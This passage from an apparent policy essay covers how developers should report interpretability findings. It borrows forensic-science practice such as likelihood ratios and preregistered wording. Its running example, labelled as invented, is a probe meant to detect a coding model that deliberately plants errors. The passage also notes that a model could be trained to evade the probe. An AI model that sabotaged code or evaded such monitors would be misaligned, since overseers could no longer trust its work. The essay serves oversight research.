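| Categorical conclusion | "The model does not plant errors in code." | That the fault is absent, which a probe that misses one faulty model in ten cannot establish |
| Result with error rates | "The probe did not fire. In tests it fired on 90% of faulty models and 1% of sound ones." | How the probe performed on models with known answers |
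| Likelihood ratio | "This silence is about 3.6 times as probable if the model is sound as if it plants errors." | The error rates, and how likely the probe is to work on this model |
| Phrase of support | "This silence gives weak support to the proposition that the model is sound rather than faulty." | The ratio, and a published scale that ties phrases to ratios |
| Probability with confidence | "There is about a 1 in 3,600 chance that the model plants errors. Confidence in this estimate is low, because nobody has tested the probe on this model." | The ratio, the starting odds and all the other evidence |

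An executive can act on a categorical conclusion at once, but can't tell how likely it is to be wrong. The writer has in effect decided that the remaining risk is small enough to ignore, when the executive should decide that. *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements* (2024) calculates likelihood ratios for categorical statements in five forensic fields, but calls them "ballpark" figures because the experts and samples in a study may not resemble those in a particular case.

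A reader can calculate the ratio from the error rates, but someone in a hurry may mistake 90% for the chance that the model is sound. The rates also describe only the test models, so a reader who forgets that the probe may not work on the new model will calculate a ratio of 9.9 instead of 3.6.

Assessors can multiply a likelihood ratio by their own starting odds. If they mistake the silent probe's ratio for the odds of a fault, they will think there is a 22% chance of one. Slides from the Netherlands Forensic Institute, published by the US standards agency NIST, show a standard footnote warning that the conclusion is not the probability that a hypothesis is true. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* suggests adding a few examples of starting odds and the odds that result. For the silent probe, a 1 in 10 chance of a fault would fall to 1 in 33, and a 1 in 1,000 chance to about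 1 in 3,600.

Phrases are easy to read and to compare across methods, but their meaning depends on the scale used. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* reports that one published scale labels ratios between 30 and 100 "very strong evidence". On the European forensic scale, the same ratios are only "moderate support". The study also found that its ratios for facial identification were modest compared with the phrases in use. Writers should therefore give the number first and the phrase second, as the DNA framework recommends.

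Only the probability can be compared directly with a threshold, but readers may credit the probe with the whole figure. Most of the reassurance in "1 in 3,600" comes from the starting odds of 1 to 1,000, and the probe lowered those odds only by a factor of 3.6.

The form of the statement may matter less than the rest of the document. *Current state*, a review of research on DNA evidence, describes an experiment by Bali and Martire in which lay readers saw an entire expert report. The form of the conclusion had no significant effect on their assessments. Earlier studies that did find an effect showed people only short extracts.

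### Counts or percentages

Natural frequencies express probabilities as counts of cases. Of 100,100 models like the new one, 100 would have the fault. The probe would fail to flag about 28 of those, and it would also not flag 99,000 of the 100,000 models without the fault, so about 28 in every 99,028 unflagged models would be faulty. A reader who has only percentages must combine 0.1%, 28% and 99% to reach the same answer.

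Counts (natural frequencies) help, but most people still get Bayesian problems wrong. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which 24% of participants succeeded with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. In their own experiment, many participants converted the counts back into probabilities and then could not solve the problem. *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences* reports success rates of 14–17% with natural frequencies. Diagrams seem to help more. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, participants gave correct answers 42% of the time when they read the counts in a text and 60% of the time when they saw them in a tree diagram.

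In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) compared counts with likelihood ratios. They asked 329 medical and psychology students how likely a person was to be infected after one positive test, and then after two.

| Format | Correct after one test | Correct after two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | 36% | 5% |
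| Odds and likelihood ratios | 22% | 11% |

Likelihood ratios worked better for two tests because students could just multiply again, which is a reason to use them when a developer has several independent findings. But students also rated the same test as more accurate when they saw its likelihood ratios, so the format may make a method look better than it is.

Even the best of these figures is too low for a release decision. Assessors should do the calculation themselves and report the result with the counts, so that readers can check it.

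### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Developers may worry that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments and on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, some participants read a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The sentence reduced average trust in the figure from 4.5 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale. The range reduced it to 4.3, a drop that was not statistically significant.

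Across the four experiments, ranges slightly lowered trust in the figures and had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced them. Adding only the word "estimated" did not make a figure seem less certain to readers. On the BBC site, readers who saw a range around the unemployment rate thought the rate less certain but trusted it about as much as readers who saw no range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and more than 10,000 participants.

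Individual readers can still react badly. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older research on environmental risks in which many people saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8–20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. These studies also concerned official statistics and public agencies. Readers may be less forgiving of a company that is uncertain about the dangers of its own product.

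The width of a range may not convey to readers how uncertain a finding is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, readers' sense of how uncertain the figure was did not change significantly. A writer should therefore explain what the width means for the decision, for example that the range includes the release threshold.

Readers should trust strong findings more than weak ones, and general warnings may not help them do that. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 people either a standard disclaimer about AI health advice or a set of cards describing specific risks. The cards lowered trust in the AI from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. They did not make people more confident about when to use it, and explaining why such systems make errors had no significant effect on trust or confidence. The study did not test whether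 people's decisions improved. Still, a system card that only lists the weaknesses of interpretability methods may leave executives warier but no better at judging a particular result.

Presenting arguments on both sides looks more promising. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong.

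| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The AI's reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

A one-sided argument made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Only the two-sided version led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Each group had 25 people, so the drop in acceptance of wrong answers, from 54% to 47%, could easily be chance. Even in the two-sided group, people were only 1.4 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one.

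*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) reviews evidence that people often find a language model's explanation of its own answer convincing when the answer is wrong. NLA descriptions may be persuasive in the same way because, although they aren't self-explanations, they are also fluent English that readers can't check. A developer who quotes one should print an error rate for that kind of claim beside it, or say that nobody has measured one.

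### A model statement

The specialists who ran the coding probe might write:

> All figures in this illustration are invented. The interpretability team considered whether the model tends to plant deliberate errors in code (A) or does not (B). The team ran a probe on 2,000 coding transcripts from release candidate 3, and it never fired. This result is 2 to 7 times as probable under B as under A (best estimate 3.6), which is weak support for B. The ratio is not the probability of B. The probe fired on 45 of 50 models trained to plant errors and 1 of 100 sound models. There is a 20% chance (range 10–30%) that it does not work on this model. The team also varied the customer, date and programming language to look for triggers, and found none. It did not test sessions longer than an hour. If the probe fires on a copy of this model trained to plant errors, the best estimate will rise to about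 10; if it does not, the estimate will fall to about 1.3.

The range reflects two uncertainties. After 5 misses in 50 trials, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 20%. The chance that the probe does not work is a judgement, which the team puts between 10% and 30%. The less favourable and more favourable ends give:

1 / (0.7 × 0.20 / 0.99 + 0.3) = 2.3

1 / (0.9 × 0.04 / 0.99 + 0.1) = 7.3

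If the team printed this calculation in an appendix, it would provide the kind of uncertainty analysis that Lund and Iyer consider critical. The whole range falls within "weak support", so the phrase is accurate whichever figure is right.

The assessors can then add their own sentence: "Starting from odds of 1 to 1,000, the chance of the fault is about 1 in 3,600 (range 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 7,300)." If the executive's threshold is 1 in 5,000, the executive can see that it lies inside that range, so the evidence doesn't show whether the chance is above or below the threshold, and the test on a faulty copy is worth running.

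Sometimes specialists have no data from which to calculate a ratio. They can still report what they saw:

> All figures in this illustration are invented. In 4 of 300 coding transcripts from release candidate 3, an NLA produced text describing an error in the code as deliberate. The team considered two propositions: the model planted these errors, or it made them by accident. The team gives no likelihood ratio or phrase of support because nobody has measured how often the NLA produces such text for accidental errors. The result is a reason for further tests. The team could estimate a ratio by running the NLA on errors known to be accidental and on errors from models trained to plant them.

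Writing that the NLA's text is "consistent with deliberate sabotage" would be as uninformative as the hair testimony at Steven Avery's trial.

### Templates for the gap between evidence and claim

A well-written statement about a probe can still be used to support a much larger claim, such as "the model is safe for customers". Several proposals from 2026 would make the gap between the statement and the claim visible.

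Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that a model's behaviour in use depends on its weights, the software around it and the setting. Evidence about one level is therefore not enough for a claim about a higher one. In their own test, a prompt asking for help with checking answers moved Claude Opus 4.7 to the top score for such help in all 12 transcripts, but made no difference to GPT-4o. They propose a template with six fields, which a developer might adapt to the coding model like this:

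| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Level of the claim | Deployment: the model will not plant errors in customers' code |
| Evidence about the model | Probe silent on 2,000 transcripts; ratio 2 to 7 |
| Evidence about interaction with users | Not measured |
| Surrounding software | One coding tool, the same throughout |
| Setting | Simulated customers; no human review of the code |
| Scope that the evidence supports | Release candidate 3 with this tool, in sessions under an hour |

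A reader without technical training can see that the first and last rows don't match. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept "not measured" as an honest answer. They admit that a developer could fill the template with such answers and still make the larger claim, but any reviewer could then point out the inconsistency.

Two other proposals draw attention to the weakest part of the evidence. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) recommends publishing, beside each safety result, how fully someone could reconstruct the decisions behind it from the surviving records, with a separate score for the weakest link. Konrad and colleagues turn their conditions for deployment into a six-part profile, in which strong interpretability evidence can't make up for a missing required part.

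*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system that gathers published results for 5,816 models and displays them in separate views for researchers and policy readers. In the paper's audit, about 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. Where a developer and an outside group had reported the same result, the outside groups had supplied 16.6% of those settings and the developers none.

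### Agreeing the wording before the analysis

A completed template can't show whether the developer chose its propositions or wording after seeing the results. Reuel and colleagues leave pre-test commitments to preregistration, in which researchers file a dated plan before collecting data.

For the coding probe, the plan would name the two propositions, the model version, the transcripts and the alarm threshold. It would also contain the sentence that the team will publish for each possible result:

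| Result | Ratio | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| The probe fires | 72 in favour of a fault | "Moderate support for the proposition that the model plants errors" |
| The probe stays silent | 3.6 in favour of a sound model | "Weak support for the proposition that the model does not plant errors" |
| The team cannot complete the run | None | "The test was incomplete and supports neither proposition" |

Suppose the probe fires and the team then notices that the transcript concerned a security review. The team might be right that the probe reacted to someone else's error. But if it replaces the original proposition with "the model often plants errors" without saying so, the published ratio will no longer be an answer to the executive's question. Under the plan, the team has to publish the agreed sentence first and give its new explanation separately, labelled as post hoc and in need of its own test.

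The plan can also contain general wording rules. For example, writers must give the detection rate whenever they write "the probe found nothing", and they must write "the NLA's text described" instead of "the model knows". An editor who knows nothing about interpretability could enforce both rules.

Developers should also separate the people who measure from the people who decide, as courts do with expert witnesses. The probe team could submit its ratio before it learns the assessors' starting odds or the planned release date. By then, the assessors would have recorded their odds and the executive would have set the threshold. The executive could ask the team to clarify its statement but not to change the ratio.

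Specialists who work in isolation may answer a question that nobody needs answered, so the executive, the assessors and the specialists should agree on the propositions at the start. Konrad and colleagues recommend reporting any later disagreement about the result instead of averaging it away, and preserving minority views under their authors' names.

### Practical objections

The figure "3.6" may look more exact than the evidence allows. Giving a range partly addresses this, and replacing the number with a phrase would only hide the same judgements. The concern is justified, though, when a number has no data behind it. All three American defence attorneys interviewed for *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science* opposed numerical statements without an empirical foundation. By this standard, the 20% chance that the probe does not work is the weakest number in the model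 statement, so the team should label it as a judgement and give its reasons.

A 150-word statement fits in the executive summary, with the working in an appendix, so decision-makers can read it without searching a 200-page document. Only findings that support a claim in the safety case need a statement. Writing the statements also takes time. Reuel and colleagues note that checklists impose a heavy burden and that such documentation has not been widely adopted, so they fill in much of their record automatically from existing sources. A developer could likewise take the model version, transcript count and error rates from its test logs.

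Developers have an interest in making their products look safe. Wording agreed in advance leaves less room for flattering language, and a dated list of planned analyses lets outsiders see which results the developer didn't report. Konrad and colleagues want independent reviewers to examine how a developer produced its evidence, though they add that such a review can't replace the evidence. Outside reviewers could also run a blind test of the probe on a mixture of faulty and sound models.

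Disclosure could also help someone misuse a model. Anyone with the probe's exact direction and threshold could train a model to evade it, and published test prompts could end up in the training data of later models. Konrad and colleagues would publish the scoring rules and types of failure but withhold sensitive tests and private data. Error rates and likelihood ratios are little help to an attacker, so this risk is not a good reason to omit them. Gaps in testing are harder to disclose safely. An executive needs to read a sentence like "It did not test sessions longer than an hour", but an attacker could learn from it where to look. The developer could say publicly that the tests did not cover some kinds of session, and give the full sentence to the executive and the outside reviewers.
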